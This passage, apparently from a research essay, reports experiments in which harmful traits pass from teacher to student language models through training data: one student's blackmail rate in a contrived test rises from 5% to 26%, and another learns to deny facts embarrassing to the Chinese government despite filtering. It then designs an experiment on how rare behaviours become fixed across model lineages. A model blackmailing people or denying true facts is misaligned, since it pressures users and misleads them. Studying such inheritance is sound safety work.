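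- Students trained without any answers that mentioned Google or Gemma were just as negative, although they no longer identified as Gemma. The student was therefore not imitating what it knew about Gemma.
- The difference remained after allowing for the length of the answers, and it was similar across five training runs with different random seeds.

Two more harmful traits transferred, but not to every student. Gemma 4 31B blackmails someone almost every time in one contrived test. When two other models learned from its answers, an Nvidia model's blackmail rate rose from 5% to 26%, while a Qwen base model's stayed at 0% to 1%. In another experiment, a small Llama model learned from a Qwen model that often denied facts embarrassing to the Chinese government. Even though a filter had removed the few China-related examples from the training data, the student denied about 35% of such facts, compared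 with 1% before training. By contrast, students that learned only finance in the study by Yu and colleagues picked up no censorship.

As in Gemini, replacing answers worked better than deleting them. Deleting the role-play prompts left the Nvidia model's blackmail rate at 26%, but having another model answer them reduced it to 9%. Adding 660 China-related questions with honest answers cut the Llama model's denial rate to about 5%.

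Each of these experiments covers a single step from teacher to student, so they measure inheritance, not fixation. They show that a trait's appearance in a successor isn't evidence that somebody rewarded it there. They also suggest that filtering out creature words might not have been enough to stop GPT-5.5 from inheriting the goblin habit.

### An experiment to measure the chance of fixation

No experiment has yet measured how often a rare behaviour takes over a lineage of language models at different levels of reward. Such an experiment would be affordable with small models. The behaviour could be a harmless marker, such as an invented word at the end of an answer, which software can count without error.

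Each lineage would start with 100 training answers, one of them marked. A fresh copy of the same base model would learn from them and write 1,000 new answers. The experimenters would draw the next 100 training answers from these, giving marked answers a weight of 1 + s and the others a weight of 1. They would repeat this until the marker disappeared or spread to every answer. The value of s would vary across groups of lineages, from negative through zero to positive.

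Kimura's formula gives a 1% chance of fixation when s is zero and about 5% when s is 0.025. The experiment needs about 330 independent lineages in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing these rates at the 5% significance level. If the experimenters relied on the theoretical 1% and measured only the rewarded group, 110 lineages would be enough, and four or more fixations would count against neutrality. But students may not copy frequencies faithfully, so the neutral group is necessary.

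Other comparisons with a neutral group need different numbers of lineages:

| Selection coefficient | Marked answers at the start | Predicted chance of fixation | Neutral chance | Lineages per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3% | 1% | 1,700 |
| −0.025 | 1 | 0.03% | 1% | 1,100 |
| −0.025 | 10 | 0.4% | 10% | 100 |

Detecting negative selection takes much less compute when lineages start with ten marked answers, because neutral lineages then reach fixation often enough for a shortfall to be noticeable. Lineages that start with a single marked answer take less compute than their number suggests, since most lose it within about ten generations. A neutral group of 330 such lineages would need roughly 3,700 training runs in total.

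The main threat is a bias in how the students learn. If each student used the marker 10% less often than its training data did, this would have a much larger effect than a reward of 2.5%. The experimenters should therefore measure the bias in a pilot study and adjust the weights to cancel it before they add any reward. They should also decide in advance what counts as fixation, for instance at least 95 marked answers out of 100 for three generations, because a student may occasionally leave out the marker even when every training answer has it.

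A similar experiment with people shows why the experimenters should examine individual runs as well as averages. In *Drift as a Driver of Language Change*, Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) taught about 390 people an invented language with two plural endings. In the drift condition, where both endings were equally common, most people chose between them at random, but about a third used only one. Few behaved like the learner that the drift model assumes. Their statistical method even indicated selection in one part of this condition, probably because that result relied on only about 17 people. Language models trained with different random seeds might also fall into distinct types, which an average would hide.

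The results would be easier to interpret if each lineage also had five unrewarded markers as control traits. It would also help to set s back to zero in some of the rewarded lineages once half the answers had the marker. The marker should then take over in about half of those lineages if only the reward had made it spread, and in more than half if the students had themselves become biased towards it.
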